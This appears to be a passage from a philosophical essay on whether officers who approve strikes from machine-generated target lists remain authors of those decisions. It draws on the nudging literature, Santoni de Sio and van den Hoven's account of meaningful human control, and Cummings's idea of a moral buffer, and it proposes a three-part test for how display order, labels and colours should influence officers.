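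Most critics of machine recommendations want commanders to answer for their orders. But briefings also frame a commander's choices, so if framing took the decision away from the officer, commanders wouldn't be responsible for orders they gave after a briefing either. These critics therefore need an objection that applies to machine recommendations but not to briefings.

The idea that framing takes a decision away also seems to assume that the officer had already made one. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, points out that people often have no fixed preference until they choose. A long-time vegetarian is unlikely to order a steak, but her choice among unfamiliar vegetarian dishes might change if the menu were in a different font. An officer is in much the same position when a warehouse she has never heard of appears on her screen. She may have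 firm views about hospitals, but she has none about this warehouse, so the display has no judgment to override. It can still shape the judgment she forms, and someone with no prior view may be easier to sway.

### Decisions that the order changed

The comparison is less effective against a critic who worries only about decisions that the presentation changed. Suppose the brigade commander would have chosen a different plan if the operations officer had presented it first. Whether the order to bomb the bridge is still hers seems to depend on how the sequence influenced her choice.

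The officer may have thought both plans were good, with little to choose between them. She can then explain why bombing the bridge was worth the risk and what would have changed her mind. But she can't properly explain why she preferred it to the other plan, because part of the reason is that she heard about it first. She is plausibly the author of the decision to bomb the bridge, though less clearly of the decision to choose that plan over the other. If so, step 5 covers at least some of the decisions that arrangement changed, as the argument requires.

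But suppose she approved the strike only because the operations officer gave the estimate of civilian deaths last, when she was already committed. If the estimate had come first, she would have rejected the strike as too dangerous for civilians. She would probably say that she weighed the danger and found it acceptable, but that explanation would be wrong, because her judgment depended on the order of the facts. It is much harder to call this decision hers, and one can accept the comparison with briefings without doing so.

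### Influence that someone designed

Some philosophers think the source of an influence matters as well as its effect. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch wrote in 2010 that nudges "may threaten the individual's control over her own choosing" (quoted in Gingerich 2015). They thought this could make a nudge as threatening to liberty as open coercion. In another passage, which appears in Collins's *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, they compare a driver who wears a seat belt only because the law requires it with a person who brushes his teeth because of a subliminal message. The driver has still made a choice, although from a limited set of options, while the person brushing his teeth has not made one.

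Hausman (2018), in *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism*, compares two employers. One trains her staff to compare retirement plans and then requires them to choose. The other sets the default so that most of her staff end up with the plan she considers prudent. Hausman thinks the second employer is trying to control her staff, even if she means well, because their choices result partly from her tactics rather than wholly from their own evaluations. An unplanned arrangement of the options might have the same effect on them, but it would not be an attempt at control. He argues that calculated nudging is avoidable, even though options must always be arranged in some way.

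Till Grüne-Yanoff similarly argues that governments can decline to nudge and so avoid a suspect relationship with their citizens. In *The Power to Nudge*, Schmidt describes the underlying worry as one about "alien control", meaning power that the people under it cannot control.

Wilkinson argues that whether a nudge manipulates people depends on what the nudger intends. An employer who enrols staff in a pension by default, and is glad when those with good reasons opt out, is not trying to control them. He adds that even manipulation leaves a person's autonomy intact if they agree to it. An officer might sort her own list by urgency because she knows she tends to leave urgent cases too late. On Wilkinson's view, she would have no grounds for complaint if the order swayed her.

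Applied to targeting, this reply implies a difference between two officers who see identical lists in the same order. The first officer's list is in the order that reports arrived. For the second officer, a contractor chose that order after noticing that it led to more approvals. Both officers think the same thoughts and approve the same strike, but on this reply only the second has had her choice subjected to someone else's will.

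Enoch's *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* offers an explanation of how events in a contractor's office could affect whether a decision is the officer's own. Enoch imagines a man who keeps kosher but finds bacon tempting. The owner of the cafeteria where he eats puts the bacon below eye level to help him resist. The man can still take the bacon, and leaving it accords with his deepest commitments. But "because he keeps kosher" is no longer a good enough answer to why he left it, since a full answer has to mention the owner. If the bacon had ended up there for no particular reason, its position would have had the same causal effect, but in most contexts it would hardly be worth mentioning. Enoch thinks that full autonomy requires a person to act on their commitments because they were in control, and that the owner's plan weakens this connection.

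An officer's commitments would include her standards for when a strike is justified. If she saw the first screen and someone asks why she approved the warehouse as a target, "because it met her standards" may be the whole answer. If she saw the second, a good answer might also have to mention the contractor. This makes the reply more plausible, but it also makes authorship depend on which facts are worth mentioning in an explanation. Enoch admits that this varies with context and that the details are unsettled.

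If the reply is right, many briefings are also at fault. The operations officer put the air strike first because he wanted the commander to choose it, and an experienced chief of staff may know exactly which words will persuade her. If deliberate influence means that the commander is not the author of her order, she is the author only when her staff have no preference or are bad at getting their way. Designed influence may therefore be a fault in some screens and some briefings, but it does not distinguish the two.

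Even where the contractor's aims matter, the officer may still be an author of the decision. Enoch rejects Hausman and Welch's suggestion that authorship passes from the person nudged to the nudger, because an action can have more than one author. The operations officer and the commander, for example, can both be authors of the order to bomb the bridge. A contractor who designs a screen to get more approvals may likewise be partly the author of a strike without making the officer less answerable for it. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, similarly warns that people can guide their own choices and still serve the designer's ends.

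### Carolyn, Naïve Bill and two vendors

The source reply relies on a distinction between designing an influence and letting one occur. Ivanković and Moles argue that this distinction loses most of its moral importance once the designer knows what effect each layout has, a position they call the evidence-based view.

They change Carolyn from a senior official to the manager of a single cafeteria, and suppose that she can predict fairly well what customers will choose under every layout, including the current one. A disgruntled customer who has read about cafeteria design in a magazine complains that she is manipulating him. She replies that she had to use some layout and knew roughly how each would affect customers' choices, so she would have been choosing those effects whichever layout she picked.

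Naïve Bill has spent one week at Heuristics School and understands the effect of only one layout. When he takes over a cafeteria and tries that layout, the customer's complaint is fair, because Bill could have chosen a layout whose effect on people he didn't know.

Carolyn and Bill both control the layout, because either can move the desserts. They differ in whether they control the effects on customers, which also requires knowing what those effects will be. Carolyn can't avoid having this control, while Bill has it only when he uses his one trick.

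A third manager, James, shows why leaving a layout alone is no excuse. After protests, the cafeteria sacks Carolyn, and the remaining staff happen to recreate her layout almost exactly, without understanding it. James, who knows as much as Carolyn did, takes over, sees what the layout does and happily leaves it in place. Ivanković and Moles think the customer has just as much reason to complain about James as about Carolyn, although James has not moved anything.

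Suppose a software vendor has tested three versions of a targeting screen on officers, using the same practice cases each time. In this invented example, officers approved 55 percent of the strikes with the existing screen, 62 percent when the model's confidence came first, and 48 percent when the estimate of civilian harm came first. The vendor keeps the existing screen and says it has not tried to influence anyone. But it knows that officers would approve about 7 more or 7 fewer strikes in every 100 with the other screens, so keeping the existing one is also a choice, and the vendor has to defend it just as it would defend a change.

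Another vendor has run no tests, but its designer has heard that red outlines make people more willing to approve strikes and adds them for that reason. This vendor is in Bill's position. It could have chosen an outline without knowing the effect, so if it is accused of steering officers, it can't reply that some steering was inevitable. If the designer had picked red only because it shows up well on a map, the vendor would have controlled the screen but not its effect on approvals.

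This knowledge can be rough. Carolyn doesn't need to predict what any one customer will eat, just as a casino can expect most gamblers to lose over time without knowing who will stay at the roulette table. The vendor with test results likewise knows to expect the 7 decisions in 100 without knowing which officers will make them. The person choosing needs little expertise when there are few options. Ivanković and Moles mention a prison warden who has only two colours of paint and good evidence that one calms prisoners and the other makes them more aggressive.

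But the designer does have to know how the alternative layouts would affect officers. A designer who can predict the effects of only some layouts is not in Carolyn's position, because that designer could choose a layout whose effect they can't predict. This may be true of most designers of targeting software today. The main military experiments have not tested the effect of moving the same target up and down a list, so unless vendors have run better tests in private, few designers can claim that controlling the effect on officers was inevitable.

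The view also seems to reward ignorance. A vendor that never tests its screens doesn't gain control over their effects, and so avoids one kind of complaint. Ivanković and Moles concede that an organisation could in principle keep behavioural experts away from design, but they doubt this would work for long as the knowledge spreads, and think it would usually give up too much. A vendor of targeting software that avoids finding out whether its screen leads officers to approve bad strikes may also be negligent, whether or not it is steering anyone.

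Critics can also distinguish between intending an effect and merely foreseeing it. The vendor that kept the 55 percent screen may have wanted only to save money. Ivanković and Moles reply that the distinction matters less when the effect is fairly certain. They cite experiments by Joshua Knobe in which people often judged merely foreseen harms as if they were intended. This is weak support because the experiments show how people judge such cases, not whether they judge them correctly. The experiments also found that people usually don't judge foreseen benefits as intended.

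A better example is a cafeteria manager who gives iron-enriched food the best spot. Most customers benefit, but it could seriously harm those with haemochromatosis, a condition in which iron builds up in the organs. The manager is responsible for that harm even without intending it. Ivanković and Moles argue that the manager should therefore be equally responsible for foreseeable harm from a layout that someone else left behind. A vendor is in the same position if it knows that the screen it inherited leads officers to overlook clinics.

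### What the evidence-based view leaves open

Ivanković and Moles excuse Carolyn for arranging the food, but not for what the arrangement promotes. Similarly, the vendor with test results can dismiss the complaint that it chose a layout knowing its effects, but not the complaint that the layout leads officers to approve strikes they ought to reject.

Their argument is about whether Carolyn has wronged her customers, and doesn't directly settle whether the customers' choices are their own. It could even strengthen the worry about authorship. If Carolyn can't avoid controlling the effects on her customers, that excuses her, but it doesn't give the customers more control. Similarly, an officer could have no complaint against a vendor and still not be the author of her own approval.

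The view does remove the source reply's safe case, though. Hausman and others contrast designed layouts with layouts that simply happen, and suggest that the chooser is freer in the second kind. James's cafeteria layout arose by accident, and an expert decided to keep it. If his customers author their choices, then Carolyn's do too, since they face almost the same layout and a manager with the same knowledge. If neither group does, then people lose authorship whenever someone in charge of their surroundings understands them well. A commander would lose authorship of her orders when a capable chief of staff replaced a clumsy one, even if both gave her identical briefings. Very few people would accept that, so it is more reasonable to conclude that design alone doesn't defeat authorship.

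### How much influence is too much

Whether framing takes the decision away from the officer may depend on how strong the influence is. Enoch thinks that autonomy comes in degrees, and that a nudge reduces it more when the nudge does more to explain the choice. If nearly everyone sticks with the default pension, an employee's own judgment does little to explain her membership, but it explains much more if the default has only a slight effect. He applies the same idea to a department chair who wins over a dean with a good-looking presentation. The dean's decision is a little less autonomous than it might have been, but Enoch finds it hard to imagine human life without such influences. Most staff briefings would presumably fall into the same category.

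Hausman objects to calculated nudges but suspects that they are too weak to threaten autonomy seriously. He cites a trial in which reminders, payments and social support failed to get heart patients to take their medicine. He writes that nudges are "small potatoes" compared with stirring up fear or hatred. But taking pills for months is very different from making one decision in a minute or so. The Patriot experiments are a closer and less reassuring comparison, because changing the order of the same facts changed what trained officers did.

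A vendor's test results can give a rough idea of how many approvals depend on the screen. Suppose 80 of 100 officers approve a strike on one screen, and 76 of 100 similar officers approve it on another. If the two groups are alike, at most 76 in 100 would approve on both screens. At least 56 would, because 20 would reject the strike on the first screen and 24 on the second, so at most 44 would reject it on at least one. So between 56 and 76 of the 80 approvals on the first screen, or 70 to 95 percent, would also have happened on the second.

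If 80 officers approve on the first screen and only 20 approve on the second, at most 20 of the 80 would have approved on both. At least three-quarters of the 80 approvals therefore depended on which screen the officer had.

| Approve on first screen | Approve on second screen | First-screen approvals that would also happen on the second |
|---|---|---|
| 80 in 100 | 76 in 100 | 70 to 95 percent |
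| 80 in 100 | 20 in 100 | 0 to 25 percent |

An armed force would have good reason to worry about the second pair of screens. But these group figures don't identify the officers whose approvals would have changed, or show which screen is at fault. The first screen might be leading officers to approve a strike they should reject, or the second might be hiding evidence for the strike.

The strength of an influence doesn't depend on whether anyone designed it. Ivanković and Moles point out that a new layout can replace a stronger influence with a weaker one. For example, a previous manager may have put desserts in front of customers for no particular reason, and those who want a balanced diet may have struggled to resist them. Similarly, a list in order of arrival could sway officers more than one that a designer had carefully tested.

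If authorship comes in degrees, responsibility might too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* raises the possibility that someone who gives in to ordinary manipulation is less free and perhaps less responsible for what they do, and notes that few philosophers have explored this possibility. A military court can reduce an officer's sentence if she was less responsible, but it still has to decide whether she is guilty. It would also need to ask whether she could have noticed the influence and resisted it, because an officer who follows the screen without using her own judgment may be to blame for that.

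None of this contradicts step 6, which leaves open whether very strong framing can take authorship of a decision away from the officer. But nobody has said how strong the framing would have to be, and a threshold based on strength alone would have odd results. For example, a display that labeled a building "children's hospital" in large letters could cut approvals for a strike from 80 percent to almost none, yet few people would say that the officers who rejected the strike had not made the decision themselves.

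### Machines that extend a person's will or replace it

A critic can also deny that step 5 applies to machine lists by arguing that officers who approve strikes from them have stopped making decisions at all. Wood gives a detailed version of this view, contrasting systems that extend a person's will with systems to which a person hands it over.

Wood's example of the first kind is an autonomous weapon. An officer wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square of the map. She has a weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers, so she sends it at night, when construction crews are unlikely to be working. She can't call it back. Wood thinks she is still the author of what it does, even if it hits a bulldozer, because she decided in advance what it should attack, where and when, and took its limits into account.

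Decision-support systems are Wood's main example of the second kind. The machine recommends a target before a person starts to think about it. Wood expects the recommendation to frame everything that follows, especially if people believe that the machine judges better than they do. In his view, an officer who simply defers to the machine has stopped acting as a moral agent, even though she formally makes every decision. He allows that not all such systems have this effect, and that design and training make a big difference.

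If framing takes the decision away from the commander, it can't be only because the recommendation comes first, since a briefing also reaches her before she has formed a view. Wood's point about deference is stronger, but it applies to deferring to people as well. A commander who signs whatever her chief of staff puts in front of her has also handed over the decision, with no software involved.

Wood considers the objection that officers set the parameters of a recommendation system in advance, much as they do for an autonomous weapon. He answers that the person planning an attack with an autonomous weapon has to think through the whole engagement, whereas the person using a recommendation system comes in after the machine has reached its result. But at the XVIII Airborne Corps, staff check detections against documents the commander has approved, so a recommendation that passes this check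 partly carries out a decision the commander has already made. The documents may rank missile launchers above trucks, but somebody still has to decide whether to strike a particular launcher when a family lives next door.

### The moral buffer

Cummings argues that a computer interface can become a "moral buffer", creating psychological distance that lets people detach from the harm they cause. Physical distance adds to this effect, and so does a tendency to treat the computer as an authority or even an agent. In a small study she cites, 29 computer science students tended to hold computers at least partly responsible for computer errors.

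Cummings's main civilian example is APACHE, a hospital system that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant doctors only to consult it. But she warns that if it is usually right and the staff are overworked, a doctor may come to feel that the computer made the decision to turn off life support. She also criticises a military planning tool for using a cheerful cartoon dog as its help feature, because the dog could make planning an attack feel more like a game.

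A person can wrongly feel that a decision wasn't theirs. The doctor who turns off the machine has made a decision, whatever the software recommended, and a moral buffer may just be a comfortable way of denying it. But the buffer can lead to a real loss of authorship over time if people stop weighing decisions they feel aren't theirs. This may have happened to the officer who approved the warehouse because it was next on the list and the lawyer had not objected. Cummings also notes that people tend to feel less responsible for a task when they work in a group, and suggests involving as few people as possible in a decision. That advice conflicts with the usual reason for adding reviewers, that they may catch mistakes.

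Some evidence suggests that the software alone doesn't determine this kind of deference. Cummings describes flight-simulator trials in which Linda Skitka and colleagues told some participants that they would have to justify their strategies and results. Those participants missed fewer problems that the automation had failed to flag, followed its wrong advice less often and performed better overall. If this carries over to targeting, two officers with the same screen could differ in how far they judge its recommendations for themselves, depending on whether they expect to have to give reasons. The critic who says that approvals of machine recommendations have no author may then be right about many of them, but the causes would include deference and a lack of accountability as well as framing.

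### What the argument defeats

The argument refutes the objection that an approval can't be the officer's own whenever someone framed the options. By that reasoning, no decision a commander made after a briefing would be the commander's own, and the replies don't overcome this problem. They do show that an approval can stop being the officer's own through deference, or perhaps through very strong framing.

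Suppose a vendor tests two new screens, and each leads officers to reject 7 more strikes in every 100 than the existing screen does. One shows the age of the imagery beside each target, and the additional rejections are of targets whose pictures are weeks old. The other shows some targets, chosen at random, in faint grey type, and the additional rejections are of those targets. An officer who rejects a strike because the imagery is old can give that as her reason, but an officer who rejects one because the type was faint has no such reason to give, and would probably be embarrassed to learn what had swayed her. The source and strength of the influence don't explain this difference, because the same people designed both screens, knew their effects, and changed the same number of decisions with each. The difference must therefore lie in the kind of framing.

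## Framing that tracks the reasons for and against a strike

The main reply to the inevitability argument is that framing can help an officer make the decision her own when it varies with the reasons for and against a strike, but gets in her way when it varies with something else. Its proponents accept that every display influences officers and that influence alone doesn't take a decision away from them. A reason here is a fact that counts for or against the strike under the law of armed conflict, the commander's orders or morality. The age of the imagery bears on whether to strike in this sense, unlike the shade of the type or a vendor's need for more approvals before its contract comes up for renewal.

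### Recommendations that nobody spells out

Critics and defenders of nudging long agreed that nudges bypass people's reasoning. Critics thought this threatened autonomy, and defenders answered that something would bypass people's reasoning even without nudges. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), the philosopher Neil Levy rejects the assumption they shared and argues that well-designed nudges give people reasons.

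Levy counts a mental process as reasoning if its function is to respond to reasons in a way that reflects their force. The habit of favouring the first item on a list can qualify, because people who write lists often put their best suggestion at the top. Someone who leans towards the first item is then following an implicit recommendation. Ordering the dish a waiter recommends is not irrational, even if the diner would otherwise have chosen another. On this view, voters who favour the first name on a ballot are applying a sensible habit where the order is not a recommendation, because it was set by a draw or the alphabet.

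Levy also discusses a study in which 54 percent of lung specialists said they would order a CT scan for a patient with certain symptoms. When the researchers said that another doctor had already ordered the scan, 71 percent let it go ahead. The researchers called this a bias because they thought only the clinical facts should matter. Levy answers that a qualified colleague's decision is itself evidence about what the patient needs. His answer also applies to an officer who takes a target a little more seriously because it is in Maven's "Sent for Approval" column.

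People rely more on defaults and frames when they are tired or busy. Levy thinks this can be sensible, because a person with no time to assess a claim is temporarily less expert and should give other people's judgment more weight. On this view, it would be reasonable for an officer to rely more on the list late in her shift if the list is good. A bad list would do the most harm at that point, because she would be least able to catch its errors.

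If a layout gives people reasons, a bad one gives them bad reasons, much as a lie does. Levy concludes that leaving a bad layout in place can damage autonomy more than changing it would. Grill argues similarly, but on different grounds, that an inherited layout needs as much justification as a new one.

### What a choice of words reveals

Psychologists have found evidence for part of Levy's account. People are more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it was full before, so the phrase conveys something about the cup's history that "half full" doesn't, although both describe the same amount of water. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) describes another experiment, in which people read about either a strong or a weak research team and then described its record to a manager. They were more likely to mention the number of successful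 projects if the team was strong. A manager who gives a bigger budget to a team with "30 successes out of 50" than to one with "20 failures out of 50" may therefore be responding to real information about the team's strength.

In *Framing effects and rationality*, Sher and McKenzie derive this from the rules of probability. If speakers use a wording more often when a condition holds than when it doesn't, hearing that wording should make a listener more confident that the condition holds.

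Suppose an analyst writes up 100 targets, each with an 80 percent chance of being valid, and privately thinks half of them are sound. She can describe each target as "80% likely valid" or "20% likely not valid". She uses the positive wording for 90 percent of the targets she thinks are sound and 60 percent of those she doubts, or 45 and 30 targets. An officer who reads the positive wording should therefore put the chance that she thinks the target is sound at 45 out of 75, or 60 percent. She uses the negative wording for the other 5 targets she thinks are sound and the other 20 she doubts, so an officer who reads it should put the chance at 5 out of 25, or 20 percent. The officer would be mistaken to ignore this difference.

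Now suppose that software writes the entries from a template and always uses the positive wording. The analyst trusts 50 of the 100 targets, but all 100 get the same wording, so the officer learns nothing from it and her estimate should stay at 50 percent. If she reacts to it as she would to the analyst's choice of words, she is responding to a recommendation that nobody made. She can learn about a target from a feature of the display only if that feature would have been different for a different target.

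The theory also has a gap. Each version of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem uses the same wording for both programmes, and McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown how the shared wording could amount to a recommendation of one of them.

### Effects stronger than the evidence

In *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, Grundmann (2021) thinks that Levy has shown only how a rational person might respond to a nudge, and that people usually respond differently. Grundmann thinks most nudges trigger mental shortcuts that react to cues and largely ignore further information.

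Suppose a supermarket tells its customers that it has put its products on the shelves at random. Eye-level placement then can't be a recommendation, but Grundmann is sure that customers would still slightly favour eye-level products because they are easier to reach. He also argues that defaults are too powerful to work only as advice. A default suggests that someone recommends the option and probably had grounds for doing so, which is weak evidence in its favour. Yet changing the default for organ donation affects the number of donors more than years of open appeals from doctors and politicians. Frames even work on people who consider an imaginary case alone, with no speaker to take a hint from.

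His evidence that people ignore contrary information includes Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, in which people had to say which of three lines matched a fourth. When actors posing as participants gave an obviously wrong answer, the real participants agreed with them 37 percent of the time, although they could see the lines.

According to Grundmann, Levy thinks his explanation is better because it covers both defaults and framing, while laziness explains only defaults. Grundmann replies that conspiracy theories also explain a great deal with a single cause. But he concedes that most nudging effects could be rational responses to implicit advice, and that settling the question will take much more research. He cites a review of many studies in which implicit recommendation was one of the two main causes of default effects.

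The supermarket example is Grundmann's guess about what shoppers would do, and the organ donation figures partly reflect people who never think about donation, whereas an officer who has to approve each strike must consider it. His general point is still serious for targeting. Even if first place on a list is some evidence that a target is good, an officer can give it far too much weight, and she can keep doing so after learning that it means nothing. Levy could accept both as failures of a process whose function is to respond to reasons. But Parmer complains that Levy says too little about how the process works for anyone to judge whether it has failed or was never reasoning.

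### Reasoning well from a misleading screen

An officer can also reason well and still be misled. Keeling (2017), in *Autonomy, Nudging and Post-Truth Politics*, makes this objection to Levy's essay *Nudges in a post-truth world*, which defended "nudges to reason", such as presenting unwelcome evidence through a source that people already trust. Keeling imagines a choice where only two facts matter. Someone who knew either fact alone should choose the first option, but someone who knew both should choose the second. A speaker who mentions only one fact leads the listener to the wrong option through the listener's own reasoning. A targeting screen could mislead an officer in the same way by showing that a missile truck drove into a barn last night but not that it left before dawn.

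Levy accepts that this kind of deception is wrong. He argues in *Nudges to reason* that people can deceive each other by any means, including argument, so deception is no special reason to distrust nudges. This is a good answer to a critic who wants to ban nudges and keep arguments. It is little help to the officer, who needs to know whether her screen is misleading her even if an argument could have misled her too.

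Keeling's other example is a law that makes a newspaper print arguments against its own politics. He thinks this would disrespect the readers, because the state ought to treat them as people who chose their paper for good reasons. Levy replies that readers can still decide what to read. An officer would have even less cause to complain if software showed her the evidence against a strike, because she isn't making a personal choice and has a legal duty to verify the target.

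### When the officer still guides herself

Parmer asks what it takes for a nudged person to guide their own action, and examines the rules of thumb that nudges prompt people to use. One is satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. Customers who see fruit at the entrance to a cafeteria may take it because it is good enough, without comparing it with the cake further on.

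Parmer argues that a person who follows such a rule can be reasoning well if the rule suits the situation and draws on their own view of what matters, and if they set it aside when they see a reason to do something else. That reason may outweigh the reasons for the first choice, as when a shopper decides that the cake is worth the walk. Or it may cancel them, as when she suspects that whoever arranged the food wanted to sell her the worst of it, so that meeting the fruit first is no reason to take it.

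Suppose the officer has one aircraft, needs one target, and approves the first candidate on the list that meets her standards. If the list is sorted by confidence, she rejects A because a strike would probably kill six civilians, rejects D because it offers too little military advantage to justify two civilian deaths, and approves B. If the list is sorted by military advantage, she starts with C and approves it because she finds one expected death acceptable for such a valuable target. She applies the same standards both times and could defend either strike, but the order of the list determines which target she approves.

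An officer who approves whatever is at the top isn't using her own standards. Parmer makes this point with ballots. Even if the order of names happened to match the candidates' quality, choosing the first name would be a bad rule for voters who didn't know this, because they would see no reason for it. Levy is less demanding. Under a test by the philosopher John Doris, an influence defeats a person's agency if she wouldn't accept it as a reason once she knew about it. Levy objects that people can be wrong about their reasons.

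Levy may be right about rationality, but authorship requires something closer to Parmer's condition. An author must be able to answer for her decision, and an officer can't answer for a strike by citing a pattern she has never heard of. If the list has a heading that explains its order, she can at least consider whether that order gives her a reason.

But self-guidance doesn't rule out exploitation. In another of Parmer's cases, a grocer puts snacks with high profit margins by the entrance and better snacks by the tills. His customers check that the first snacks are good enough, take them, and reason well throughout. Parmer thinks the grocer still manipulates them, by relying on their good reasoning to serve his own ends. A vendor that also sold munitions could do the same by listing first the acceptable targets that need its most expensive bomb.

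### The tracking condition

A theory of meaningful human control from outside the nudging debate includes a similar requirement. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for such control. The tracking condition is that a system should respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its situation. The tracing condition is that at least one person involved in its design or use should understand what it can do and recognise their own responsibility for its effects. They adapted the tracking condition from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility, in which people control an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons.

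To check whether a system meets the tracking condition, one can change a relevant fact and see whether the system's behaviour changes. If a clinic opens beside a weapons store, the store's entry on the screen should change. A display can track reasons no better than its data does, so the entry won't change if the records are out of date, as they were for the school in Minab.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote about whole systems, including the people in them, and such a system can respond to reasons even if some features of its screen don't. Their condition also doesn't specify how strongly each feature should affect the officer, which Grundmann's objections suggest matters a great deal.

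### A test in three parts

These arguments can be combined into a test for any feature of a display, such as its order, a label or a colour:

1. Does the feature vary with a decision-relevant reason?
2. Does its pull match that reason's weight?
3. Can the officer notice the feature and discount it when it misleads?

The first part applies the tracking condition to a single feature. A note giving the age of the imagery meets the condition. Faint grey type fails it if the software assigns the type at random, and a position near the top fails it if the target is there because of an expensive bomb.

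In the second part, "pull" means how much the feature changes an officer's chance of approving the strike, and "weight" means how much the reason ought to change it. The large "children's hospital" label passes even if it cuts approvals almost to zero, because the presence of a children's hospital is among the strongest reasons against a strike. A red border marking imagery as two hours older than usual would fail if it cut approvals by half.

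The third part covers failures that the designer didn't foresee. Parmer knew of no direct test of whether seeing a reason to do otherwise stops people from acting on a nudge, but later experiments on framing are somewhat encouraging. *From preference shifts to information leaks* (Ghasemi, Harris and Newell, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,211 people, who read descriptions such as "a 90 percent chance of winning" or "a 10 percent chance of losing". The wording consistently had less effect when the speaker and the listener were competitors, as it should if people treat it as advice. But when the speaker had little freedom to choose the wording, the effect shrank only occasionally. People seem better at discounting a rival's advice than at noticing when the wording isn't advice.

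Noticing an influence also seems to help only if people have a reason to resist it. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, studied sentences such as "Girls are just as good as boys at math", which imply that boys set the standard. Among participants who did not mention the sentences as an influence on their answer, 77 percent said boys were naturally more skilled after reading that version, compared with 35 percent after reading the version with the groups reversed. Among those who did mention them, the gap was smaller, at 51 and 29 percent. It was not smaller when the sentences concerned groups with no stereotype about their ability in maths. The researchers did not control who noticed the sentences, so those who noticed may have differed in other ways, such as already disliking the stereotype.

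An officer might also resist a misleading feature without noticing it, for example because she always checks for clinics. De Marco and Douglas defend the general point in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*. The third part of the test requires more than this because an officer who has noticed the feature can also report it and explain why she went against it.

### The four candidates in five displays

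Sorting by time left gives D, B, C, A. D has an hour left, which is a reason to review it soon but has no bearing on whether it is worth striking. If each expected civilian death has a weight above 1.32, D's score under the earlier formula is below zero, so the right decision is probably to reject it quickly. The order passes the first two parts if it changes only what the officer reviews first. It fails the second if she is more willing to approve D because it is at the top, or because a countdown beside it makes her feel she has to act.

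The length of the queue should determine how strongly the display directs her attention. At 72 seconds each, she can review all four candidates in under five minutes, so she will get to D wherever it is on the list. In a queue of 200, she can review only 50 entries in the hour, so she will miss D if it comes after the 50th. A heading that reads "sorted by time left" makes the order easy to notice.

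**Ranking by confidence alone** gives the order A, D, B, C. It passes the first part, because the probability that a target is valid is one of the most important reasons, but it gives the other reasons no weight. Even an officer who ignored civilian deaths would put C first and A third, since probability multiplied by advantage is 6.3 for C, 4.86 for B and 4.6 for A. An officer can discount the order only if the display also shows her the other columns.

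Alphabetical order has nothing to do with the merits of the targets, so it fails the first part and should have no influence at all. It does best on the third part, because anyone can see that a list is alphabetical, but that may not be enough. Ghasemi's results suggest that people often keep responding to a presentation even when the speaker had little freedom to choose it.

**Past approvals.** Software can also learn which targets officers tend to approve and list similar ones first. Past approvals are good evidence only if the officers were judging the targets and not responding to an earlier display. If they were judging the targets, their approvals are like the testimony of many experienced colleagues, and Levy's lung specialists were right to give weight to that of one. Suppose that two kinds of target are equally good, but one has usually been at the top of the list and the other in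 tenth place. With the approval rates of 45 and 15 percent used earlier, the software would learn that officers approve the first kind three times as often and would keep it at the top. Each new batch of approvals would then seem to confirm that it belonged there.

The learned order may still partly reflect good judgment, since officers presumably rejected many bad targets wherever they were listed. But nobody looking at the screen can tell how much of a target's rank comes from that judgment and how much from its old position. So even an officer who notices that the list is in a recommended order can't work out when to discount it.

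Suppose the designer sets the weight on each expected civilian death at 1.4. C then scores 4.90 and B scores 4.86, and the display shows C as number one in large type and B as number two. The order varies with the reasons, so the display passes the first part. But it would favor C over B just as much if C had scored ten times as high. Lowering C's probability from 0.70 to 0.69 would reverse the order, and few models are accurate to one percentage point. If the scores are hidden, the officer can't tell how close the two candidates are.

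| Display | Varies with a reason? | Pull matches its weight? | Can she discount it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time left | Yes, for what to review first | Only if it doesn't affect approval | Yes, with a clear heading |
| Confidence alone | Yes | No | Only with the other figures in view |
| Alphabetical | No | No | In principle, though habit may persist |
| Past approvals | Partly | Unknown | Hardly |
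| Near tie as first and second | Yes | No | Only with the scores in view |

### Reasons that conflict

None of the five displays passes outright, and a critic may say that none could. The chance of hitting the right target, the military gain and the danger to civilians all count, and they favour different candidates. Choosing any sort key therefore means choosing how to weigh them, and calling the result "reason-tracking" only hides that choice.

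The conflict is limited for these candidates because the weight on civilian deaths affects the order of only two of the six pairs. Under the earlier formula, B overtakes C when the weight rises above 1.44, and D overtakes A when it rises above 0.49. B and C both score higher than A and D at any weight, including zero. A display could therefore show B and C in one group and A and D in another, without ranking the members of either. It could randomize the order within each group.

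This grouping also suits people whose values aren't exact. McKenzie and colleagues point out that rationality doesn't require a person to have a precise exchange rate between two things they care about. Suppose a commander thinks each expected civilian death should count for somewhere between 1 and 2 points. Her values then put B above A but leave B and C unranked. If one officer strikes C and another strikes B after seeing the two in a different order, neither has necessarily made a mistake. McKenzie and colleagues also mention Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who was torn between joining the fight against the Nazis and staying with his mother. His difficulty was deeper than a vague exchange rate because he was committed to two ways of judging his choice. A single ranked list would have misrepresented his problem.

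The critic can reply that the formula isn't neutral either, because it lets a large enough military gain make up for any number of deaths. This is correct, and some reasons shouldn't be weighed in such a formula at all. The law forbids attacking a working hospital with no military use, whatever the gain. In Parmer's terms, the hospital's status cancels the reasons for striking instead of outweighing them. A display should therefore mark such a site as barred instead of ranking it near the bottom, where a change of weights could move it back up.

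The objection therefore succeeds against a single ranked list presented as following from the reasons alone, but it doesn't show that all displays are equally partisan. Sorting by confidence puts four pairs in the wrong order, even though the formula orders each of them the same way at every weight.

### Whose weights

A display can respond to all the right facts and still weigh them as the designer would. Suppose the designer uses a weight of 1 and the commander would use 2. C scores 5.3 and comes first on the designer's list, but with the commander's weight it would score 4.3 and should come second to B. An officer who works from the designer's list strikes C, perhaps without ever learning that the commander's weight differs, and a bystander probably dies because of that difference.

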